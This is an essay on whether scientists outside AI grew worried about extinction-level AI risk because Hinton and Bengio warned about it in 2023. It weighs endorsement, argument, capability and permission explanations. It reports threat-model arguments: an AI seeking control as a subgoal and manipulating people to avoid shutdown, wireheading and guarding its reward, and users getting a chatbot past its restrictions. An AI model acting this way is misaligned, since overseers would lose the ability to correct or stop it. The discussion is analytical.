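# Did scientists outside AI come to worry about it because Hinton and Bengio did?

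## The 2023 warnings and four explanations of why concern rose

In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT, warned publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Over the following months, concern appeared to grow well outside their field. The warnings may have caused this, but the same months also brought new AI systems of the kind that had alarmed the two men, and anyone with an internet connection could try one and become worried on their own.

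An *outside scientist* is a working scientist whose own research is not in machine learning, such as a physicist, biologist or cognitive scientist. Outside scientists weigh evidence in their work, but they usually cannot check a claim about neural networks at first hand, so they must either work through the subject or trust someone who knows it. *Deference* means adopting or strengthening a belief because someone thought to know better holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. The belief at issue concerns *extinction-level risk*, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Hinton also warned about job losses and faked videos, often in the same interviews, but those are separate concerns.

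### Two founders of deep learning

Deep learning lets a computer learn from examples, so nobody has to write out the rules. The program is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple units that loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit holds a number and affects others through connections of varying strength. Engineers stack the units in layers, and a network with many layers is called "deep". They train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the connections until its answers improve.

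Backpropagation, which Hinton helped to develop, works out which connections in a network to change. It measures the error at the output and passes it backwards through the layers, so that each connection gets its own correction. Hinton demonstrated the method in a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, according to *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award* (2019), the prize announcement as reprinted by the German research centre DFKI. Bengio came up with word embeddings, which represent words as patterns of activity so that a network can process and translate text. Yann LeCun, who had worked in Hinton's laboratory and later alongside Bengio at Bell Labs, developed the convolutional networks that made image recognition efficient.

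For decades most of their colleagues thought neural networks were a dead end. Hinton began working on them in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, three years after a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had left the field with the impression that they were nonsense. "People thought I was just completely crazy," he recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. Wide acceptance came only in 2012, when Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in identifying objects in photographs, by a large margin. The Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (citation reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019).

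By 2023 Hinton and Bengio had won a prize, and they had also been right when nearly everyone else in the field was wrong. Journalists explained Hinton's importance this way. Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for *The New Yorker*, told the interviewer in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton had kept going while nobody thought the technology would work. Hinton's standing rose again on 8 October 2024, when he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), Hinton's share recognised the Boltzmann machine, a network that uses tools from statistical physics to learn the characteristic features of a kind of data. The Nobel came seventeen months after his warning, so it cannot explain anything that happened in 2023, but physicists who have heard him since the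 award have been listening to a laureate in their own subject.

Neither man had a record of predicting imminent danger, and their warnings reversed their earlier views. Bengio told the *Communications of the ACM* in 2019 that "it might take a very long time before we reach human-level AI", and Hinton had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

### From ChatGPT to the Statement on AI Risk

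OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to produce text from enormous quantities of writing. Employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) reproduced. It had a million users within five days. After two months it had 100 million monthly users, according to The Star's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023).

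GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that it scored in roughly the top 10% of candidates on a mock bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in roughly the bottom 10% (insideHPC, *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam*, 2023). These were the company's own figures, and Guzman noted in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023) that some key limitations remained. Still, a lawyer or a chemist could understand that improvement without knowing anything about neural networks.

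The *pause letter*, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated eight days later. The institute, a nonprofit that works on AI, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The concerns in it range from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". According to Fortune (2023), the letter had more than 1,100 signatories by the time the press picked it up on 29 March. Bengio was among them.

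Hinton did not sign the letter calling for a pause. He did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still worked at Google, and he did not think a pause was feasible. After he left, he told Reuters that the idea was "utterly unrealistic", but added that he was among those who see an existential risk.

The *New York Times* reported Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) quotes him on machines that outsmart people: "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away. Obviously ..." On 3 May he repeated the warning by video to a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bengio told the Associated Press the same day that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though more optimistic by temperament.

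*A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), the agency's report, also carried two sharp objections, so readers who wanted to defer to an expert that week had to choose which one. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT), called the fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had kept quiet during his decade there about harms already under way.

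On 22 May, Bengio set out his case at length in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (Bengio, 2023). He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". He granted that no such system existed yet, but wrote that the knowledge of how to build machines smarter than people across the board looked closer than most people had expected a year before.

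On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested keeping it to one sentence. The 22-word statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". It does not mention a pause, how the harm would come about or what anybody should do. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message", and the statement's brevity let people sign who would have disagreed over a longer one. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Hinton and Bengio were among them, but LeCun had not signed.

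Roose also wrote that the organisers first showed the sentence to a few eminent people, including Hinton. It later reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. Later signers could therefore have known who had already signed.

### Four explanations

The *endorsement explanation* is the claim that concern rose because respected founders of the field voiced it. For example, a geneticist who has barely thought about the subject reads that Hinton is frightened and becomes somewhat frightened too. The organisers of the Statement evidently expected prominent names to influence people. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) opens with the two Turing Award winners and later ranks them as the two most cited computer scientists. This shows how the organisers campaigned, but not whether they persuaded scientists outside AI.

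According to the *argument explanation*, people met reasons for concern that were new to them and found them convincing. The pause letter supports its claim of profound risks by citing a dozen books and papers, among them Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and eleven of the twelve date from 2022 or earlier. If arguments persuaded people in 2023, they were mostly arguments published years earlier that had now reached new readers.

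The *capability explanation* is that concern rose because people saw what ChatGPT, GPT-4 and later systems could do. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Hinton. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quotes, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and he attributed the change to the larger systems that Google and OpenAI had been building. This makes the endorsement explanation hard to separate from the capability explanation, because a geneticist who defers to Hinton is indirectly relying on a conclusion he drew from what AI systems could do.

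The last explanation, the *permission explanation*, is that people who already worried felt able to say so once eminent figures had. The preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes concerns about the most severe risks as "difficult to voice" and gives creating "common knowledge" as one of the Statement's purposes, meaning that people hold a view and also know that others hold it. Hendrycks called the Statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. He was in a position to know, but he was also the Statement's organiser. His remark was about people who build AI, so it doesn't show whether scientists outside the field had also been keeping quiet about their worries.

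Each explanation carries its own expectations about timing, about who should change, and about the reasons people should give.

| Explanation | When concern should rise | In whom | What they should say when asked why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Somewhat after Bengio signed in March; more sharply after 1 May and 30 May | People who heard of the warnings and know the two men's standing, whether or not they use AI | They name a person: Hinton is worried, and he would know |
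| Argument | At scattered dates, whenever someone reads or hears the reasoning | People who spent time on the subject, some of them well before 2023 | They can restate the reasoning and point to the step that convinced them |
| Capability | From December 2022, again after 14 March 2023, and with each strong system since | People who used the systems or watched them at work, including those who could not name Hinton | They describe something a system did |
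| Permission | Public declarations jump after 1 May and 30 May, while anonymous answers hardly move | People who already worried, above all those with a reputation to protect | They report having worried for years |

The last column needs careful interpretation because answers to "why?" will probably understate the role of endorsement. Scientists take pride in judging for themselves, so few are likely to say they believe something because a famous man does. One who deferred in May and read the arguments in July may sincerely remember the arguments as the cause. By contrast, answers will probably overstate the role of permission, since "I was always worried" is a flattering thing to say afterward, and only a record from before 2023 can confirm it.

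Several of these processes can affect the same person. A warning from Hinton may send a physicist to Bengio's essay, and an afternoon with GPT-4 may make the essay believable. A useful way to distinguish the explanations is to ask how much less outside scientists would have worried if the two men had kept silent. Under the endorsement explanation, they would have worried much less, while under the permission explanation they would have worried just as much but said so less often. Under the argument and capability explanations, the two men may also have contributed by drawing attention to reasons or machines, but others could have done the same.

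### Why the dates do not settle it

The possible causes of concern in 2023 came too close together for a yearly survey to separate their effects. Bengio signed the pause letter barely two weeks after GPT-4's release, the first founder of the field to put his name to a call to stop. Hinton's departure was reported 48 days after the release, and the Statement followed eleven weeks after the release. Even a monthly poll would have needed to ask similar groups of people the same question in early March, mid-April and June.

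In May, the White House also called in the heads of the leading AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". Altman then signed the Statement, as did the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone who became more concerned that month because they trusted authority may have been trusting a company head or a government rather than Hinton or Bengio.

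A common cause could also explain the timing. GPT-4 could have independently frightened Hinton and, around the same time, a marine biologist who had never heard of him. So if her worry came after his, that is only weak evidence that he influenced her.

The pause letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May, according to the Future of Life Institute, and 31,810 on a copy of the page from 2026. About 87 percent of the signatures had therefore come in by four days after the news of Hinton's resignation. Hinton's warning can hardly have produced those signatures, though Bengio's name may have helped attract them. This is modest evidence, because open letters gather most of their signatures early whatever happens next, anybody could sign, and a person who wanted a pause did not necessarily believe in extinction-level risk.

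Later events offer slightly better chances to tell the explanations apart. New systems have kept arriving, not always with a new warning from one of the field's founders. If the capability explanation is right, concern should have risen even after releases that came without a warning. The Nobel Prize raised Hinton's authority in a single day without adding a new argument or system. Surveying scientists just before and just after the announcement on 8 October 2024 would have come close to isolating the effect of endorsement.

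The larger obstacle is that most of the available survey data concern AI researchers or the general public, not scientists in other fields. AI researchers have the least need to defer, because they can examine the systems themselves, and many knew the arguments years ago. Members of the public may never have heard of the Turing Award. Outside scientists probably know more than the public about who Hinton and Bengio are and are less able than AI researchers to check their claims, which could make them more inclined to defer than either group. Their training in doubting authority could equally make them less inclined. Conclusions about outside scientists therefore rest partly on inference from other groups' answers.

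## Whether Hinton and Bengio offered new arguments

If Hinton and Bengio gave reasons in 2023 that nobody had published before, an outside scientist who grew worried that year may have been responding more to the reasons than to who gave them. If Hinton and Bengio mostly repeated older reasons, it is puzzling that those reasons had worried so few people before.

### Digital and biological learning

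Hinton begins his argument by comparing two ways of building a machine that learns. He presented the argument in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, and the abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) gives its steps in order.

An ordinary computer keeps its software separate from its hardware. This lets different machines run exactly the same program, but it takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. An analog device, which computes with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, could use far less energy. Each device differs slightly from the next, and a suitable learning procedure could exploit the quirks of the one it runs on. The brain works roughly like this, but the knowledge fits only that device. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies.

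A younger analog machine can learn from an older one by imitating its outputs, but Hinton describes this sort of education as "slow and painful". Digital copies have a shortcut. Suppose that n copies of a network start with the same connection strengths, or weights, w. Copy number i studies its own batch of data and works out a change Δᵢ. Every copy then adopts the weights

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

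and so benefits from data that only the others saw. This works because any given connection does the same job in every copy. No two brains match up in that way, so a physics teacher can't add her own adjustments to a pupil's brain and has to talk instead. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, according to Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. At that rate it would take about 13 years to dictate the weights of a network with a billion connections, at 16 bits each.

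Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton told the BBC that copies of a network share what they learn, as if 10,000 people all automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned. This overstates the sharing a little, because copies pool their changes while engineers are training the network but don't normally update one another while answering users' questions.

The Cambridge abstract adds a second advantage. Digital machines can use backpropagation, which works much better for very large networks than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton also told the conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in early May that large language models have far fewer connections than a person but know a thousand times as much. If so, their learning procedure may store more in each connection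 than the brain's does.

All this shows that a network can learn from more experience than a person can, but not that it learns as much from each piece of experience. Bengio granted in his May essay that evolution had given brains useful tricks for learning that AI systems still lacked. Hinton hedged his own conclusion, writing that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". He repeated the comparison that autumn in the abstract of another talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023).

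### From better learning to a loss of control

Hinton uses subgoals, the intermediate aims that help to reach a larger one, to explain how a machine that learns better than people might endanger them. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he compares an AI system to soldiers whose general says only "Kill the other side" and leaves them to work out where to point their guns. People will want AI systems to fill in details in the same way, since a system that needs instructions for every step is of little use. Getting more control, unlike most subgoals, helps with nearly every task, so a capable system would tend to adopt it whatever its owners had asked for.

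Hinton argues that a system much smarter than the people in charge of it would talk them out of switching it off, as an adult could win over a group of two-year-olds in charge by promising them free candy. It would have learned manipulation from every novel and from Machiavelli. Brown reports that Hinton told the conference that even a system unable to act directly could manipulate people into acting for it. He offered no remedy, and told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that nobody knows how to prevent such systems from ever wanting control.

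LeCun objected that AI systems would have no destructive drives unless people built them in. The subgoal argument is meant to answer this objection, because a system with no inborn love of power could still pursue control as a means to its other goals. Nick Frosst, who was Hinton's first employee at Google Brain in Toronto and later co-founded the AI company Cohere, raised a different objection. He told Toronto Life that large language models only predict the next word and therefore lack "the potential to go rogue". Hinton replies that predicting the next word well requires understanding the text. That may be true, but it doesn't fully answer Frosst, because a system could understand a text thoroughly and still pursue nothing. Hinton's worry also depends on somebody giving the system goals and the freedom to act on them. He acknowledged this at the conference, where he said his big worry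 was that sooner or later someone would "wire into them" the ability to create subgoals.

### The steps of Bengio's essay

Bengio dealt with that gap openly in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He wrote that the language models of the day had "little or no agency", but that programmers had already turned one into a goal-driven system, Auto-GPT. His essay looks like a proof, with numbered hypotheses and claims:

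1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine. To deny this, Bengio says, one must either bring in something supernatural or hold that intelligence depends on what the machine is made of.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet.
3. Engineers could therefore build a superintelligent system that sets and pursues its own goals. They already know how to train goal-directed systems, though less capable ones.
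4. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity. If people asked it to fix climate change without spelling out what counts as harm, it might design a virus that kills much of the population.
5. Somebody could therefore build a rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known.

The last claim uses the word "could", and Bengio concedes twice that a possible harm might not happen. He responds to the hope of building only well-behaved systems by arguing that nobody has yet worked out how, and that a slight mismatch between human aims and a system's aims may do great damage when the system is far more powerful than people.

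He then describes several ways that an AI capable of great harm might come to cause it. The simplest requires a person who wants to kill a great many others, a published recipe and cheap enough hardware. He points out that a nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, whereas users needed only a few months to get ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions on violent and racist speech. Harm could also occur without anyone intending it, if an army or a company gave its system more independence to beat a rival and the system adopted a harmful subgoal. A system might also find a way to obtain its reward without doing the task, which researchers call wireheading, and then put protecting that reward above everything else. Bengio compares this to a company that lobbies to change the laws meant to restrain it. Finally, competition among developers would tend to favour more autonomous systems, in a process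 similar to natural selection among animals.

Bengio's argument is easy to follow, but it does not establish a risk of extinction. It shows that someone could build a dangerous system, but not that the system would defeat the people and other AI systems that opposed it. Bengio assigns no probability to any step.

### What was already in print

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing questioned the common belief that a machine cannot think for its owner. In 1951 he predicted, as quoted in Toronto Life, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should then "expect the machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would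 tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Bostrom developed that idea in *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2019 Russell centred *Human Compatible* on the danger of giving a machine an objective that doesn't match what people want, and Bostrom published a paper on technologies that would let a small group destroy civilisation. Hendrycks wrote about natural selection among AI systems in March 2023. Bengio's notes cite Bostrom's 2019 paper, as well as Russell and Hendrycks.

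| Step in the 2023 warnings | Earlier version | What Hinton or Bengio did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines overtake people and take control | Turing, 1951; Good, 1965 | Restated it |
| Digital copies pool what they learn | Bostrom, 2014 | Hinton tied it to a working procedure and compared it with analog hardware |
| Control helps with almost any goal | Omohundro, 2008; Bostrom, 2014; Russell, 2019 | Restated it with everyday examples |
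| A badly specified goal leads to great harm | Russell, 2019 | Restated it |
| A few malicious people could do enormous harm | Bostrom, 2019 | Bengio applied it to chatbots whose restrictions users had already got round |
| Competition favours autonomous systems | Hendrycks, March 2023 | Bengio restated it |
| Machines may be smarter than people within about 5 to 20 years | Various forecasts | Both men revised their own forecasts sharply |

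The step about copies comes closest to being new, although neither the engineering nor the idea that copying would give AI an edge over people was new. Bengio supports the step with papers from 2012 and 2016 on training one network across many machines. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* includes a passage from *Superintelligence* that imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases so that each knows what the others have learned. Elsewhere Bostrom writes that each new copy of an artificial mind could start out with everything its predecessors knew, and Sotala lists further advantages, such as the ability to move to faster hardware. Bostrom and Sotala were describing machines that nobody had built, whereas Hinton was describing how engineers train existing ones, and he had tried to build the brain-like alternative himself. A physicist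 or neuroscientist can follow that comparison and judge a good part of it, so anyone in those fields whom it persuaded counts towards the argument explanation.

Only the people making the revised forecast were new. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, had been forecasting human-level AI by 2029 for two decades. Founders of the field have also been badly wrong about dates. In 1967 Minsky was convinced that machines would match people in nearly every intellectual skill "within a generation", according to Toronto Life. Hinton's and Bengio's ranges run to 2043, so it is too early to call them wrong. Outside scientists cannot easily check such a forecast, because it depends on a sense of which research obstacles are serious, so most listeners would have had to take the newest part of the warnings largely on trust.

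On the forum LessWrong, where users had discussed AI risk for years, one reader already knew the arguments in Bengio's essay but valued it because of who wrote it. The reader thought the essay might make a good introduction and called it "uniquely useful" that it came from an AI researcher and not from someone in AI safety.

A famous name can also lead people to old material that then persuades them. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) describes reading the *New York Times* report of Hinton's departure, rereading his own article from the 1980s and then watching a 2018 lecture by Hinton that had been available for five years. He writes that he only then understood why neural networks had become so powerful. His case illustrates how endorsement and argument can work together, but it doesn't show how often they did, because his realization was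 about what the technology could do and he had a personal reason to look Hinton up.

### How the two men say they changed their minds

Bengio's account of himself offers a little evidence on whether arguments or AI's capabilities make researchers worry. He read and commented on a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He says he understood Russell's argument "intellectually" and became more aware of a possible existential risk, but it did not change what he worked on. He still believed that AI research was on balance good for science and society, and that some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, would keep it so. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he admits to "looking the other way".

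When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical, because it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. He had published arguments that such reasoning needed missing ingredients, but as far as he could tell, GPT-4's makers had achieved this progress mainly with more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He had also been working for over two years on a method that might supply the missing ingredients. GPT-4's progress and his own work both gave him reason to think the gap in reasoning would soon close. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

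He decided to sign the pause letter at about this point, and he connects that decision with a worry about bad actors exploiting what the models know about society. In early May he told the Associated Press that his main concern was people using the systems to destabilise democracies and for cyberattacks and disinformation, according to IBJ's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don’t agree on solutions*. He says he then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture with explaining well why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. But he had signed the letter two months before that lecture and published his essay three days before it, so the lecture can hardly have started the change.

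The argument Bengio found pressing in 2023 was much the same as the one he met in 2019, but he now had new evidence about how soon it would matter. Russell's argument is that if people build machines smarter than themselves, they may lose control of them. Bengio had accepted this but thought such machines were remote until ChatGPT and GPT-4 made them seem close. The argument was still necessary, because someone who tried ChatGPT without knowing it might conclude only that computers could now write decent prose. Bengio's 2019 interview in the *Communications of the ACM* confirms that he then expected a very long wait. The rest of his account relies on memory, though he was still telling it the same way in April 2025. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says he changed direction when ChatGPT showed him that things were moving much faster than he and his colleagues had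 anticipated.

An argument played a larger role in Hinton's account, though he reached it through his own research. He told Toronto Life that he had been trying to cut AI's enormous energy use. The brain runs on about 12 watts, so he designed a form of AI that learned more as the brain does. It used less power but worked less well, and transferring what it had learned from one machine to another was slow. The result persuaded him that digital learning was better. He said he "suddenly decided" that he had been wrong to believe, for about fifty years, that the human brain would stay superior to AI for the foreseeable future.

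Rothman reports that Hinton also grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. Hinton had once answered an interview request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It first said the sentence implied that Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it said the joke implied that the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. This astonished Hinton, who had once expected neural networks to come to fruition after his death, perhaps a century in the future.

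Hinton and Bengio mainly changed their minds about what neural networks could do and how soon. Hinton told the Associated Press, as IBJ reports, that until very recently he had thought "this existential crisis was a long way off", which suggests that he had already accepted the possibility and changed his mind about the timing. AI's growing capabilities seem to have prompted both men's concern, though Bengio certainly knew the arguments for it already and Hinton may have.

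### A reversal as evidence

The warnings may have been informative even where their arguments were old, because of who was changing his mind. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia, called Hinton's announcement a "thunderclap" and told Toronto Life that one rarely sees someone changing sides in this debate. That is a reason to give the warning weight, but only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if it were true than if it were false.

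In an invented example, a listener thinks a danger has a 1 percent chance of being real. She judges that a founder of the field would have a 20 percent chance of warning about it if it were real and a 2 percent chance if it weren't. His warning therefore multiplies the odds by ten and raises her estimate to about 9 percent. A warning from a lifelong campaigner, with a 90 percent chance of warning if the danger were real and 80 percent if it weren't, would barely change her estimate. Responding this way would be a reasonable use of evidence even if she heard no new argument.

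How large the effect should be depends partly on whether the warning went against the speaker's interest. Hinton gave up a senior post at Google, and Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his dealings with the press there, advised him that joining the prophets of doom could overshadow everything else he had achieved. But Hinton was 75 and considered himself "too old to do technical work", according to the newsletter item *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, and he kept his investment in Cohere. He also gained a good deal. He received more than a thousand interview requests, dined with Canada's prime minister, advised officials in Downing Street and, out of curiosity, accepted the best-paid of several offers to speak. Saying that his life's work might end humanity also implied that it was extremely important. None of this implies that he was insincere, and he could hardly have foreseen most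 of it, but "against his interest" overstates the sacrifice.

Bengio's change of mind seems to have hurt mainly his picture of himself. He had built his identity around the idea that his work was useful, and he describes it as painful to think that he had contributed to something destructive. He argues that this kind of discomfort pushes AI researchers towards reassuring arguments, which would make a reversal like his stronger evidence for concern about AI. He adds that his own thinking is probably biased too.

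Some of Hinton's and Bengio's apparent regret came from press coverage, so an outside scientist who was moved by it was responding partly to headlines. *Fortune* wrote that Hinton had told the *New York Times* he regretted his life's work. Two days after the *Times* report, he told the Associated Press, "I don't really have any regrets about what I did." On 31 May the BBC ran a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio says he never told any outlet this.

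The reversals are also better evidence for some parts of the warning than for others. Both men changed their minds about how capable neural networks were and how fast they were improving, which is what they know best. Neither they nor anyone else had comparable experience of whether a machine smarter than people would seek control, or whether people could stop it. Bengio himself notes that there are no past dealings with such machines from which to gather statistics. Someone already alarmed by GPT-4 should also not count it twice on hearing that it alarmed Bengio, though his reaction adds a specialist's judgement that the progress was real and would probably continue.

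Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, could examine the same systems and did not change his mind. An unchanged opinion is less newsworthy, so a listener is likely to hear about Hinton and Bengio's change of mind and forget LeCun's view. Hinton playfully answered "I would go for the supermajority" when Toronto Life's reporter asked him whom a layman should believe.

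## What scientists in other fields said and signed

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has given one of the fullest accounts by an outside scientist of coming to fear AI. He won the Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a mind can arise from mindless parts. He described his fear in *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview with the podcast host Amy Jo Kim that appeared on 29 June 2023, eight weeks after the news that Hinton had left Google. Hofstadter does not work on machine learning, though some admirers count him as an AI researcher. He had energetically criticised deep learning in public, according to the forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

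### Why Hofstadter became afraid

Hofstadter learned to program as a teenager, around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. Computers struck him as extremely rigid. He saw no reason in principle why one could not think, but he expected it to take hundreds of years. He then watched machines do things he had thought were beyond them. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, other programs beat leading Go players, and later systems translated between languages, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. He told Kim that having his core beliefs collapse was "a very traumatic experience". When people asked how soon machines would eclipse humans, part of him said five years, part of him said twenty, and part of him had no idea.

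Hofstadter also had a theory of meaning that led him to take ChatGPT seriously. In the 1960s he had written a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, and he had wondered why its sentences had no meaning when his own did. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. ChatGPT sometimes failed this test. It had recently offered a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. But its words tracked the world often enough that Hofstadter felt he had to grant them meaning, and then to grant ChatGPT ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. He based this argument on his own work, not Hinton's, and people can judge it without knowing how to train a neural network.

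Hofstadter had thought about minds and machines for sixty years, but he was less reliable on how language models work. He was astonished that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction. That description is accurate while a model computes a single word. But the model then adds the word to its input and runs again, so its earlier output feeds into its later computation. Readers pointed this out in comments on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, though they disagreed about how much information the loop carries. Hofstadter's fear did not depend on this point.

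Hinton comes up only near the end of the interview. Kim asked whether anything in history had terrified a lot of smart people in a similar way, and Hofstadter answered, "Fire." He then recalled an interview in which Hinton spoke of partly regretting his life's work and guessed that AI might be as important as the wheel. Hofstadter had already given his own reasons for worrying, and he cited Hinton to convey the scale of the change. He didn't mention Hinton's arguments about copies that pool what they learn or subgoals that lead a machine to seek control.

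Hofstadter told his story after he had heard Hinton, and he could have rearranged his memories to fit it. But an older record supports him. In a 2019 book, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, described a meeting at Google in May 2014 where he told about twenty engineers, "I am terrified. Terrified." He had speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that only a generally intelligent program would ever beat everyone at chess, and he admitted that he had been "dead wrong". A music program called EMI upset him even more. He once had a pianist play two mazurkas for an audience at the Eastman School of Music, one by Chopin and one by EMI in Chopin's style. Many of the music faculty there mistook EMI's for the real Chopin.

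The capability explanation therefore fits Hofstadter best. In 2014 he still strongly doubted Kurzweil's forecast that machines would soon overtake people, and by 2023 he thought it might happen within years. Arguments also played some part, because reading Kurzweil had disturbed him long before ChatGPT existed. The permission explanation is harder to rule out, since he had voiced the fear mostly in private and spoke at length in public soon after Hinton did. But he hardly needed Hinton to go first, because he had already told a room full of Google employees about the fear and given Mitchell a follow-up interview for her book.

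Hofstadter's fear only partly concerns extinction-level risk. In 2014 he mainly dreaded that a simple program might match what Chopin did, which would make human minds seem shallow. In 2023 he called it "certainly conceivable" that AI would destroy humanity, but he dwelt more on people becoming insignificant beside something they could not comprehend. If people handed the future over to such successors, they would permanently lose control of it. His sense of being "diminished" is a different kind of loss, and a survey question about only how worried he was would not have separated the two.

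### People who deferred and people who did not

Several people deferred to Hofstadter much as the endorsement explanation says outside scientists deferred to Hinton. Kim told him that he had a unique perspective, so knowing how he felt was "very powerful". David Brooks, a columnist at the *New York Times*, called him and wrote in July 2023 that Hofstadter understood the human mind as well as anybody, "so his words carry weight". Brooks still regarded chatbots as tools, but "a lot less fervently" than a week earlier. He also found one of Hofstadter's arguments hard to dismiss, so persuasion played a part even in this unusually open case of deference.

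Matuschak (2023), in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, listed Hofstadter alongside Hinton and Bengio to show that the fear was widespread among serious practitioners. The value of such a list as evidence depends on whether the people on it formed their views independently. Hofstadter's name would have added almost nothing if he had simply deferred to Hinton. It adds something because he reached his fear years earlier and by a different route, but a reader can't tell that from the list.

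Mitchell reacted differently to the same man. She had found Kurzweil's books largely ridiculous and thought that general human-level AI was more than a century away. The meeting at Google left her confused. She wrote that hearing such opinions from people she respected forced her "to critically examine" her own. She did, and still thought that human-level AI would be much harder to achieve than the optimists supposed. Mitchell works in AI, so she is not an outside scientist, but her case shows that respect for a frightened person can lead someone to look into a question without determining what they conclude.

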